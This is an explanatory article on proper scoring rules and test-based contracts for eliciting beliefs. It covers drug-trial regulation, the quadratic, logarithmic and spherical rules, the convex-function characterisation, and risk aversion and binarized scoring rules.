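# Proper scoring rules and test-based contracts as ways to elicit honest beliefs

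## What are a scoring-rule payment and a test-based contract?

Proper scoring rules and test-based contracts are two kinds of payment that reveal what a self-interested person privately believes. Under a scoring rule, a person states the probability of an event and is paid according to a formula that depends on the stated probability and whether the event happens. The rule is *proper* if stating the true belief earns the most on average. Under a test-based contract, someone with a proposal, such as a new drug, pays for a trial and collects a reward if the data meet a statistical threshold. Their belief shows only in whether they take the test and on what terms. Scoring rules come from weather forecasting and statistics, while test-based contracts come from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties who know different things.

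In both cases one party, the *principal*, sets the payment rule and wants to know the probability that another party, the *agent*, assigns to some event. For example, a regulator deciding whether to approve a new medicine wants to know how likely it is to work. The company behind the medicine has a better idea of the odds because it has seen the laboratory work and the early patient data. But the company makes money from approval whether the drug works or not. If the regulator simply asks, a company that privately gives its drug a 10% chance has the same reason to answer "almost certain" as a company that believes it, so the regulator learns nothing from the answer. The regulator also can't easily catch the exaggeration later, because a drug with a 90% chance of working still fails one time in ten, and a single failure does not prove that the company lied.

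*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) starts from the problem that a principal who asks for an agent's belief has no guarantee of a truthful reply. In the simplest version of the model in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), every proponent gains from approval, however bad the idea. One of Tetenov's examples is school reform, where anyone could come up with thousands of proposals while knowing that they have no merit.

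### Beliefs, payoffs and tests

A *belief* is the probability p that the agent privately gives to an event, such as rain tomorrow. The *report* r is the probability that the agent states, which may differ from p. The *outcome* is what happens, rain or no rain. The agent's *expected payoff* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. These weights come from p, whatever the agent reports. The report changes only the payoffs, and a proper scoring rule sets them so that reporting r = p maximizes the expected payoff.

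A *risk-neutral* agent cares only about the expected payoff, so it values an even chance of $20 million the same as $10 million for certain. Many people would take the certain money, and companies with one product and small cash reserves might too. The main models of Tetenov and of Shi and colleagues still assume risk neutrality, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

The *null hypothesis*, or null, is the claim that the drug does not work. Statisticians condense the trial data into a *p-value*, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be small when the drug works. The p-value is unrelated to the belief p. They scale it so that, for a useless drug, the chance of a p-value at or below any threshold equals the threshold. A regulator that approves whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore approve 5% of the useless drugs that go through the trial. That 5% is the *level* of the test. Its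 *power* is the chance that a working drug passes. Raising the threshold lets through more useless drugs and more working ones.

A test at the 5% level passes 5% of the useless drugs that are tested, but the share of approved drugs that are useless can be much higher. Suppose 90% of the drugs on trial are useless, the level is 5% and the power is 80%. Of every thousand drugs, 45 useless ones and 80 working ones pass, so 36% of the approved drugs are useless. That share depends on which drugs enter the trial, which depends on what companies believe and what they stand to gain. This is why the company's private probability is still useful to a regulator with a sound test.

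### The running example

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial, which a useless drug passes 5% of the time and a working drug passes 80% of the time. If the drug passes, it is approved and brings the company $100 million, or $90 million after the cost of the trial. If the drug fails, the company loses the $10 million. If the company runs no trial, it gains and loses nothing.

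In their version the company knows whether its drug works. Shi and colleagues assume something closer to the position of a real developer, which has evidence and a hunch but no certainty: neither side knows the truth, and the company holds only a probability. Call that probability w. The company's drug passes either because it works and the trial picks this up, or because it is useless and gets lucky, so the chance of passing is

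0.80 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w) = 0.05 + 0.75w.

Multiplying by $100 million and subtracting the $10 million cost gives an expected payoff of 75w − 5, in millions of dollars.

| Belief w that the drug works | Chance of passing | Expected payoff from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −$5 million |
| 0.2 | 20% | $10 million |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | $32.5 million |
| 1 | 80% | $70 million |

A company that is sure its drug is useless would lose money on average by running a trial, so it stays away. But this depends on the size of the reward. Bates and colleagues also work through a reward of $1 billion, which is large enough that running a trial is profitable on average even for a useless drug.

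The numbers are simplified for illustration. Bates and colleagues collect estimates of what a Phase III trial costs (the large, late trial on which approval usually depends). These range from a median of $20 million in direct costs to averages of around $300 million, and they use $50 million in their own analysis of the US Food and Drug Administration. A few blockbuster drugs have had sales of more than $100 billion. The example also treats all working drugs as equally effective, when in practice a drug with a large effect passes more often than one with a small effect. It assumes that both sides know the 5% level and the 80% power. The regulator sets the level, but the power is more of a guess because it depends on how large a working drug's effect is.

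### The two payments side by side

As an example of a scoring-rule payment, suppose a forecaster states a probability r that it will rain tomorrow. The forecaster receives $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if it rains and $100 × (1 − r²) if it stays dry. The squared term lowers the payment more the further the forecast is from what happened.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. A report of 0.7 pays $91 if it rains and $51 if it does not, for an average of $79. A report of 1 pays $100 if it rains and nothing if it does not, for an average of $70. A report of 0.5 pays $75 either way. The honest report has a higher average payment than any other because this rule is strictly proper. This comparison assumes that the forecaster has no other stake in what they report.

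The test-based contract in the running example has no formula with a forecast in it. The company pays for the trial or declines.

| | Scoring-rule payment | Test-based contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | States a probability r | Pays $10 million for a trial, or stays out |
| Payoff if things go well | $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if it rains | $90 million if the drug passes |
| Payoff if they go badly | $100 × (1 − r²) if it stays dry | A loss of $10 million if the drug fails |
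| What the principal has to observe | Whether it rained | Whether the data passed the test |
| What the agent discloses | A number | A yes or a no |

In both arrangements, the principal first commits to a rule, the agent then responds based on its private belief, and a random outcome determines what the agent receives. Commitment matters a good deal in the drug case. Tetenov's regulator announces in advance which trial results will lead to approval, and the company pays the full cost of the trial before any data arrive. If the regulator could change the standard afterwards, the company's decision to run the trial would depend on its guess about what the regulator would do as well as on its belief about the drug.

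The money also comes from different places. The principal pays the forecaster. A drug regulator pays the company nothing: it grants access to a market, and patients and insurers supply the $100 million. Bates and colleagues accordingly describe the reward as a licence to earn up to a certain profit. (The Food and Drug Administration does not cap profits, so in the American case the ceiling is whatever the market will bear.)

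The main difference is that a scoring rule requires someone to eventually observe whether the event happened, and a test-based contract does not. A scoring rule works for a rain forecast because anyone can check the next day whether it rained. But nobody may ever directly observe whether a drug works. The regulator has only noisy evidence from a trial, which one useless drug in twenty passes and one working drug in five fails. It therefore cannot offer the company a scoring rule on the event "the drug works", because it would never learn how much to pay. It can instead offer a test-based contract, which pays according to the trial result.

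Because the trial result is observable, a principal could apply a scoring rule to it and pay the company for a good forecast of whether its own drug will pass. This payment elicits the company's belief p, the chance of passing, which in the running example is p = 0.05 + 0.75w. A company that gives its drug an even chance of working should report 42.5%. The report uses separate letters for the two beliefs because someone will observe the trial result, while the product's state, which w concerns, is hidden.

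### Where the two ideas came from

Scoring rules began as a way to grade weather forecasts. By 1950, meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster who knows the grading system may find it easier to study the system than the weather, and end up "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be graded by squared error. For each occasion, the grader squares the gap between the stated probability of rain and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), does the same for the probability of no rain, and adds the two. The average over all occasions runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Ten actual forecasts in the paper scored 0.19. It had rained on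 three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

Brier used his score to grade forecasts, without paying for them. The $100 payment above uses the same formula, rescaled and turned from a penalty into a reward. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that both conventions are in use, so a low score is good in some papers and bad in others. Here a higher payment is always better for the agent.

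Two years after Brier, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A confident forecast that comes true incurs a small penalty, but the penalty for one that proves wrong has no upper limit. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed the Lisp programming language, with the first clear statement of what makes a rule proper, in a short paper of 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that in his version, a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed, and the first problem is to get him to reveal what he really thinks. McCarthy added that a colleague had found an error in the paper's treatment of the case with just two possible weathers, and that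 he had lost interest before working out what was wrong. Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery fully characterised the proper rules in 2007. Today the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The work on tests started from a different problem. Scientists and regulators widely use test levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, but nobody has a good account of why. Statistical decision theory had treated the choice of level as a game against nature, which has no stake in the outcome. Tetenov's 2014 draft replaced nature with a company that profits from approval and decides whether a trial is worth the money. The later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), derives a level from the cost of the trial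 and the value of approval, and puts it at around 15% for an average Phase III trial.

In work first circulated in 2022, Bates and colleagues let the regulator tie the reward to the data in any way, instead of making it all-or-nothing. The agent picks a reward function from a *menu* of permitted ones, pays for the trial, and receives a licence whose size depends on the evidence. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, extended the economic approach to studies that test several hypotheses at once, where the right standard depends on how research costs grow with the number of hypotheses. Shi and colleagues then joined the two lines of work by showing that a well-designed menu of tests gives the agent the same incentives as a strictly proper scoring rule on the hidden state, although the principal can shape those incentives only through the test and its terms.

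## Why does a proper scoring rule make the true belief the best report?

An agent who is paid in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened can earn more by exaggerating. Suppose the agent reports a probability r, and the principal pays r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it does not. An agent who believes that the event has a 75% chance should report 100%. The honest report pays $0.75 three times in four and $0.25 otherwise, for an average of $0.625. A report of 100% pays $1 three times in four and nothing otherwise, for an average of $0.75.

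The rule fails because each extra percentage point in the report adds one cent if the event happens and takes away one cent if it does not, whether the report stands at 50% or at 98%. An agent who thinks the event more likely than not therefore expects to gain from every further increase. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this rule as an example of a natural but poor choice, because everyone with a belief above 50% reports 100% and everyone with a belief below 50% reports 0%.

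The results can be absurd when an agent makes several forecasts at once. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, considers a random draw from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Suppose the principal pays by this rule for a separate forecast on each colour. An agent who reports one third for each colour collects 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3, or about $1.67. An agent who reports zero for all three collects $2 whichever ball is drawn, even though one of those reports is bound to be wrong.

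### The quadratic rule

The solution is to make each successive increase in the report add less to the payment if the event happens and subtract more if it does not. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (r − x)², where r is the report and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rain payment is this amount multiplied by $100.

An agent with belief 0.75 who reports 0.75 receives 0.9375 if the event happens and 0.4375 if it does not, which averages 0.8125. If the agent reports 0.9 instead, the payments are 0.99 and 0.19, and the average falls to 0.79. The exaggeration costs 0.0225, which is 0.15², the square of the distance between the report and the belief. The same holds for every belief and every report, because the expected payment works out as

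p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The agent can influence only the last term, which is smallest when r = p. The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is.

A tiny increase in the report r raises the score by 2(1 − r) per unit if the event happens and lowers it by 2r per unit if it does not. For an agent with belief p, the expected gain and loss balance when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which holds only at r = p. Moving the report toward p from either side raises the agent's expected score.

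The loss (r − p)² is symmetric. Someone who believes 0.75 and reports 0.9 loses as much as someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.75. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Savage with proving that, for yes-or-no events, no other kind of rule has this property. The loss is also very flat near the truth, so the honest report is only slightly better than nearby ones. On the $100 scale, a report that is ten percentage points off costs a dollar on average, and a report that is one point off costs a cent.

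### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The quadratic rule is one of infinitely many proper rules, and a single theorem describes all of them. Write S(r, 1) for what the agent receives if the event happens and S(r, 0) for what it receives if the event does not happen. Once the agent has reported r, these are two fixed numbers. An agent with belief p then expects

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

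The expected score from a report r is a straight line in the agent's belief p, running from S(r, 0) at p = 0 to S(r, 1) at p = 1. A scoring rule is therefore a collection of straight lines, one for each report, and the agent wants to choose the report whose line is highest at its own belief.

The *value function* G(p) is the expected payoff from the best report. On a graph, it is the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of straight lines is always *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below the curve. A *supporting line* touches the curve at some point and never rises above it. Where the curve is smooth, the supporting line is the tangent.

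The theorem, usually credited to McCarthy and Savage, is that a rule is proper exactly when the line for each report r is a supporting line of a convex function G at the point r. In terms of payments,

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r × G′(r),

where G′(r) is the slope of the line. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, so that it has no straight stretches.

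To prove the yes-or-no case, suppose first that a rule is proper. Then no line is higher at p than the line for the honest report p, so the honest line has height G(p) there. The line for report r therefore touches the curve at r and lies on or below it everywhere else, which makes it a supporting line. Following it from r to its two ends gives the two formulas.

Now suppose that someone starts with a convex function G and sets the payments by the formulas. An agent with belief p who reports r expects

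p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0) = G(r) + (p − r) × G′(r).

The right-hand side is the height at p of the supporting line that touches the curve at r. Because G is convex, this height is at most G(p), and the agent gets exactly G(p) by reporting p. So reporting p is optimal. If G is strictly convex, each supporting line touches the curve at only one point, so reporting p is the only optimal choice.

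The proof also gives the price of a misreport. It is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the line that the agent chose:

loss = G(p) − G(r) − (p − r) × G′(r).

Mathematicians call this gap the *Bregman divergence*. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p + p². At a report of 0.9, the curve has height 0.91 and slope 0.8, so the line reaches 0.99 at p = 1 and 0.19 at p = 0, the two payments from before. At the agent's belief of 0.75, the line has height 0.79 and the curve has height 0.8125, so the gap is again 0.0225.

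Neyman points out that the same gap measures the value of information. Suppose an agent believes 0.5, and a study would move that belief to either 0.25 or 0.75. Under the quadratic rule, the agent expects a score of 0.75 without the study and 0.8125 after either result. The gain of 0.0625 is the gap, at a belief of 0.75, between the expected-score curve and its tangent at 0.5.

The theorem helps explain why paying r or 1 − r fails. An honest agent earns p² + (1 − p)² on average, which is a convex curve, but the lines for the reports are not supporting lines of that curve. The line for a report of 0.75 meets the curve at 0.75 and lies above it just to the left, so an agent with belief 0.6 expects 0.55 from reporting 0.75 and 0.52 from reporting truthfully. If the principal keeps the same curve and pays according to its tangents, the payments become 1 − 2(1 − r)² and 1 − 2r², which is the quadratic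 rule with the penalty doubled.

The principal can also multiply all payments by a positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing anyone's best report. The payments must be measured in whatever the agent maximizes, so for a risk-averse agent, *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applies the theorem to the utility of the money.

McCarthy had the essential idea in 1956. According to *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), he asserted that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve" but left out the proofs. Savage's 1971 version covered rules whose payments are always finite. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) gave a rigorous version that also allows an infinite penalty, but only for an agent who gave probability zero to what happened.

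Their theorem is not limited to yes-or-no events. The agent might report a whole probability distribution P over tomorrow's rainfall. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result for what they call regular rules, which give an honest agent a finite expected score and never make a misreport infinitely rewarding. Such a rule is proper exactly when the payment for outcome y has the form

S(P, y) = G(P) + g(y) − (the average of g under P),

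where G is a convex function of distributions and g plays the part of the slope of G at P. (Waghmare and Ziegel work with penalties, so their version has a concave function and the opposite signs.) With three possible outcomes the supporting lines become supporting planes, but the argument is otherwise the same.

### The logarithmic and spherical rules

To construct a proper rule, one can pick a strictly convex function and read off its tangents. For the logarithmic rule the function is

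G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

the negative of Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Its slope is ln r − ln(1 − r). Putting this into the formula for S(r, 1) gives r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) + (1 − r) ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), and everything cancels except ln r. In the same way, S(r, 0) = ln(1 − r). This is Good's logarithmic score, turned from a penalty into a reward. The loss from misreporting is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

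The spherical rule starts from G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²). Its tangents give

S(r, 1) = r / √(r² + (1 − r)²)

S(r, 0) = (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²).

These are the payments of the rule that failed, r and 1 − r, each divided by the length of the arrow from the origin to the point (r, 1 − r). This gives every report an arrow of length 1, with its tip on a circle, or on a sphere when there are three outcomes. The agent's expected payoff is then largest when the arrow for the report points in the same direction as the arrow for the belief. Exaggeration no longer helps, because the agent can change only the arrow's direction, not its length.

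Honest agents give the same report under all three rules, so the rules differ only in how much they pay and how heavily they penalize errors. Bickel puts them on a common scale, where a certain report that proves correct scores 1 and a report of 50% scores 0. On that scale, the payments when the event happens are as follows.

| Report r, and the event happens | Quadratic | Spherical | Logarithmic |
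|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.24 | −2.04 | −2.32 |
| 0.01 | −2.92 | −2.38 | −5.64 |
| 0.001 | −2.99 | −2.41 | −8.97 |
| 0 | −3 | −2.41 | minus infinity |

The three columns are close between 10% and 90% but diverge near zero. If the event happens, an agent who reported 0.1% scores almost the same as one who reported 1% under the quadratic and spherical rules. Under the logarithmic rule, each further tenfold reduction in the reported probability lowers the score by another 3.3 points, without limit.

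The shape of the value functions explains this. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) notes that the quadratic and spherical functions are smooth over the whole scale, including its ends, while the logarithmic function is smooth only between them. Its slope becomes infinitely steep as the report approaches 0 or 1. Near the left end, the tangent slopes steeply downward, so the payment at its right end is very low.

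The rules also differ in how strongly they reward care with small probabilities. If an agent believes 1% but reports 0.1%, the expected score on Bickel's scale falls by about 0.0001 under the spherical rule, 0.0003 under the quadratic rule and 0.02 under the logarithmic rule. Neyman therefore recommends the logarithmic rule to a principal who cares about the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one. However, the logarithmic rule can impose an infinite penalty, which nobody can collect. A principal can add a constant to the quadratic or spherical rule so that the agent never has to pay, but no constant is large enough for the logarithmic rule. The principal could forbid reports below, say, 1%, but then an agent with a lower belief could not report it.

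When there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper scoring rule whose payment depends solely on the probability the agent gave to the outcome that occurred. Under other proper rules, the payment also depends on how the agent divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes, which can look unfair. For example, suppose one student gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, another gives them 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%, and the first answer is right. The second student gave the right answer a lower probability but gets a higher quadratic score, because the quadratic rule heavily penalises the first student for putting 50% on a single wrong answer.

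In practice this seldom changes how people rank. Bickel studied a midterm exam at Stanford University in which students assign probabilities to four answers on each of 15 questions and receive a logarithmic score. Rescoring five years of exams from 1,030 students with the other two rules left the ranking by total score almost unchanged, with rank correlations above 0.99 between every pair of rules. On individual questions, the correlation between the quadratic and logarithmic rankings sometimes fell to 0.906.

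### A scoring rule as a bundle of bets

We can also see without calculus why proper rules work. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth p dollars to a risk-neutral agent who believes the probability of rain is p, so the agent buys it at any price below p and refuses it at any price above p.

Many everyday decisions have the same structure. Levinstein describes Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 unit of well-being with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella, because carrying it is a nuisance, and nothing without it. Taking the umbrella therefore leaves her 3 units better off if it rains and 2 units worse off if it doesn't, the same payoffs as buying five tickets at a price of 0.4 each. She takes it if she thinks the chance of rain is above 40%. Anyone who sees her leave with the umbrella learns that her belief is above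 40%, but not whether it is 45% or 95%.

To find out more, the principal can offer tickets at many prices. Imagine one ticket cut into very thin slivers, with the price per full ticket rising evenly from 0 for the first sliver to 1 for the last. An agent who reports r buys every sliver priced below r. The agent then holds a fraction r of a ticket and has paid an average price of r/2, so its profit is

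rx − r²/2.

This is the quadratic rule in another form. Because x is either 0 or 1, x² equals x, and

1 − (r − x)² = 2 × (rx − r²/2) + (1 − x).

The factor of 2 only changes the scale, and the agent has no control over the final term, which depends on the outcome alone.

Honesty is best because an agent who reports too high a number buys slivers at an expected loss, and one who reports too low a number misses profitable slivers. For example, an agent with belief 0.75 who reports 0.9 also buys the slivers priced between 0.75 and 0.9. Its expected loss per ticket ranges from 0 on the cheapest of these to 0.15 on the most expensive, and the losses add up to 0.15²/2. Doubling this gives 0.0225, the same loss as before. The loss is flat near the truth because the slivers that a small error adds or leaves out are priced at almost exactly what they are worth.

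Instead of selling slivers, the principal can ask for the report r, draw a single price at random between 0 and 1, and sell the agent a whole ticket if the price is below r. The agent's average payoff is the same. Levinstein uses this kind of randomly priced bet to explain when the quadratic rule is the right measure of error.

The true belief is the best report partly because nobody sets the prices in response to the report. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti at first defined a person's probability as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket, with an opponent choosing which. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that de Finetti came to worry that people would name a price with the opponent in mind. An agent who believes 0.75 and expects the opponent to believe 0.9 does best to name a price like 0.89,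 so that the opponent buys a ticket the agent considers overpriced. De Finetti preferred to define probability using squared error because there is no opponent to outguess.

The principal is also free to offer more tickets at some prices than at others. Let m(c) be the quantity on offer around price c. If the event happens, the agent misses out on the tickets it declined, each of which would have made 1 − c. If the event does not happen, the agent loses the price c of each ticket it bought. So

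S(r, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ (1 − c) m(c) dc, over prices from r to 1

S(r, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫ c m(c) dc, over prices from 0 to r.

Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from some with sudden jumps. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Shuford and colleagues had studied the representation as early as 1966. The rule is strictly proper exactly when there are tickets in every range of prices, however narrow. If the principal leaves out all tickets priced between 0.3 and 0.4, agents with beliefs of 0.32 and 0.38 buy the same tickets, so neither has a reason to report one number rather than the other.

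m(c) is the second derivative of the value function, G″(c), which measures how sharply the curve bends at c. A kink in the curve corresponds to a single bet at that price, and a straight stretch corresponds to a range of prices with no tickets. For the quadratic rule, m(c) = 2 at every price, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the integrals to recover the squared error. For the logarithmic rule, m(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), so the loss when the event happens is the integral of 1/c from r to 1, which is −ln r.

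The payments in the table follow from how many tickets each rule offers at each price. The logarithmic rule offers about 25 times as many tickets at a price of 1% as at 50%. The quadratic rule offers equally many at both prices, and the spherical rule offers only about a third as many at 1% as at 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the logarithmic quantities have no finite total, because they grow without bound as the price approaches 0% or 100%.

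Levinstein concludes from this that the right rule depends on which decisions the probability will inform. Someone deciding how much to pay for fire insurance needs to know whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%, so something like the logarithmic rule suits them, though imperfectly, since nobody would act differently on a chance of one in a million and one in ten million. Someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic needs to know roughly whether rain is more likely than not, and the spherical rule concentrates its bets near 50%. This is a good argument for a principal who knows what the forecast is for. A regulator that only wanted to know whether a belief exceeded 40% could offer a single bet at that price. To learn the exact belief, it would need bets across the whole range of prices, and Shi and colleagues build their menus of tests from the same kind of convex function.

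Proper scoring rules split this neatly into simple bets only for yes-or-no events. With three or more outcomes, the theorem about convex functions still holds, but no short list of simple bets is enough to build every rule. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) cites results from the 1970s showing that, in this case, the rules that can't be split further are *dense* among all proper rules, which means that any proper rule has indivisible rules arbitrarily close to it.

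## Under what conditions does truthful reporting stay optimal?

The theorem about convex curves compares expected payments, so it applies to an agent who wants the highest expected payment and has no other stake in the report. Many real forecasters don't fit that description because they dislike risk, care what the principal does with the forecast, or already stand to gain or lose from the event. The principal may also be paying several experts who can talk to each other, or may never learn the outcome.

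### Risk aversion

Suppose the principal uses the $100 quadratic rule, and the agent believes the event has a 75% chance. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* compares the honest report, which pays $93.75 if the event happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, with a report of 50%, which pays $75 either way. A risk-neutral agent prefers the honest report, but a sufficiently risk-averse one prefers the certain $75.

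An extra dollar is worth less to a risk-averse agent the more money it has. Economists represent this with a utility function u, whose slope u′ falls as the amount of money rises, and assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent weighs what it gains or loses from a small increase in the report by what a dollar is worth to it in each case, so its best report under the quadratic rule satisfies

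r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(payment if the event happens) / u′(payment if it does not).

For a risk-neutral agent, the last ratio is 1, so r equals p. A risk-averse agent who thinks the event is more than 50% likely receives more if it happens, so an extra dollar is worth less to the agent in that case and the ratio falls below 1. The agent's best report is therefore between 50% and their true belief.

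For example, suppose an agent has the exponential utility function −e^(−θz), where z is an amount of money and a larger θ means more aversion to risk. With θ = 0.023 per dollar, the agent would accept about $26 in place of an even chance of $100. If it believes 75%, it is roughly indifferent between reporting 75% and reporting 50%, and its best report is about 63%. Larger payments increase the distortion. The same agent reports about 52% when the maximum payment is $1,000 and about 73% when it is $10. A principal can therefore reduce the distortion by paying less, but small payments give the agent little reason to think carefully.

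A principal who knows the agent's utility function can make honest reporting optimal by applying the inverse of that function to a proper score and paying the result. The agent's utility from the payment then equals the proper score. For example, if the agent's utility is the square root of money, the principal can pay the square of the quadratic score.

For exponential utility, *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* describes every rule that works. The agent wants to make the average of e^(−θs) as small as possible, where s is the payment. So the transformed payments e^(−θs) must be supporting lines of a positive concave curve, which they touch from above. This is the earlier theorem turned upside down. One such rule is

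s(r, x) = −(1/θ) × ln[a + (1 − a)(r − x)²], with a = e^(−100θ).

The payments still run from $0 to $100. With θ = 0.023 and a belief of 75%, the honest report pays either $80.64 or $21.75, while a report of 50% pays $48.84 whatever the outcome. The agent values the honest gamble at about $57, so it no longer prefers to report 50%.

The weakness of both methods is that the principal has to know how risk-averse the agent is. Under the rule just described, a risk-neutral agent with a belief of 75% does best by reporting about 97%, because the correction for risk aversion rewards it for exaggerating. Some researchers instead measure each person's attitude to risk separately and correct the reports afterwards.

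### Why fixed payments cannot suit every attitude to risk

A scoring rule that pays a fixed amount of money for each report and outcome reveals very little if it has to work whatever the agent's attitude to risk. According to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Nicolas Lambert showed in 2011 that fixed payments that work for broad classes of agents can generally reveal only whether an event is more likely than not.

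The paper proves a version of this for exponential utility. An extremely cautious agent considers only the lowest payment a report could bring. If one report had a higher minimum than another, the agent would choose it almost regardless of what it believed. So every report strictly between 0% and 100% must have the same minimum payment. Two reports that pay this minimum when the event doesn't happen must also pay the same amount when it does, or every agent would choose the one that pays more. That leaves at most two pairs of payments, one that pays more if the event happens and one that pays more if it doesn't. If there are two, their higher payments must be equal, because agents at every level of caution have to switch between them at exactly 50%.

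Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no rule with fixed payments can elicit an exact probability from an agent whose utility function is unknown. They explain that the principal observes only the outcome, while the agent's belief and attitude to risk are both unknown. Unless the two payments are equal, the ratio of slopes in the formula for the best report depends on the utility function, so no set of payments can make r equal p for every agent.

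Fixed payments can reveal only which of two events an agent thinks is likelier. An agent choosing between "$100 if it rains" and "$100 if it stays dry" will pick the one it thinks is likelier, however cautious it is, because the prize is the same. To use the same method to find out whether the agent thinks the chance of rain is above 70%, the principal would need to offer a choice between $100 if it rains and a lottery with a known 70% chance of paying $100.

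### Paying in chances of a prize

A *binarized scoring rule* varies the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money paid. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) gives a version for probabilities. The agent reports a probability r. Once the outcome x is known, the principal computes the squared error (r − x)² and draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number.

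The chance of winning therefore equals the quadratic score, and the honest report maximizes it. The agent who believes 75% has an 81.25% chance of the prize if it reports honestly and a 75% chance if it reports 50%. Both reports lead to the same two results, prize or no prize, so risk aversion no longer gives the agent a reason to report closer to 50%. Honest reporting is optimal as long as the agent prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one.

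The same method works for any proper rule with a smallest and a largest payment. Schlag and van der Weele draw a random number between the two extremes and award the prize if the score exceeds it. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes an equivalent procedure, which rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of the larger of two payments. The method does not apply directly to the logarithmic rule, because an unlimited penalty cannot be rescaled into a probability.

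Edi Karni analysed a related mechanism in 2009, which earlier researchers had proposed in various forms. The agent reports r, and the principal draws a number z at random between 0 and 1. If z is at or below r, the agent gets a bet that pays the prize if the event happens. If z is above r, the agent gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability z. An agent with belief p then wins with probability

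rp + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = ½ + p²/2 − (r − p)²/2.

The first term is the chance of getting the bet on the event and winning it. In the second term, 1 − r is the chance of getting the lottery instead, and (1 + r)/2 is the average value of z when that happens. The total is highest at r = p. But a misreport lowers the chance of winning by only half as much as under the binarized rule, which matters when the person has another reason to misreport.

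Karni's mechanism is the randomly priced ticket with the price measured in chances of winning. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents it as a list of 100 questions. The first asks whether the agent would rather have $20 if the event happens or a 1% chance of $20, and the chance rises by one percentage point with each question, up to 100%. The agent names the question at which it would switch from the bet to the lottery, and the principal picks one question at random and carries out the agent's choice. If an agent believes the event is 75% likely but names 90%, it gets the bet when the lottery offers an 85% chance, though it would prefer the lottery. Lying can only replace an option the agent likes with one it likes less.

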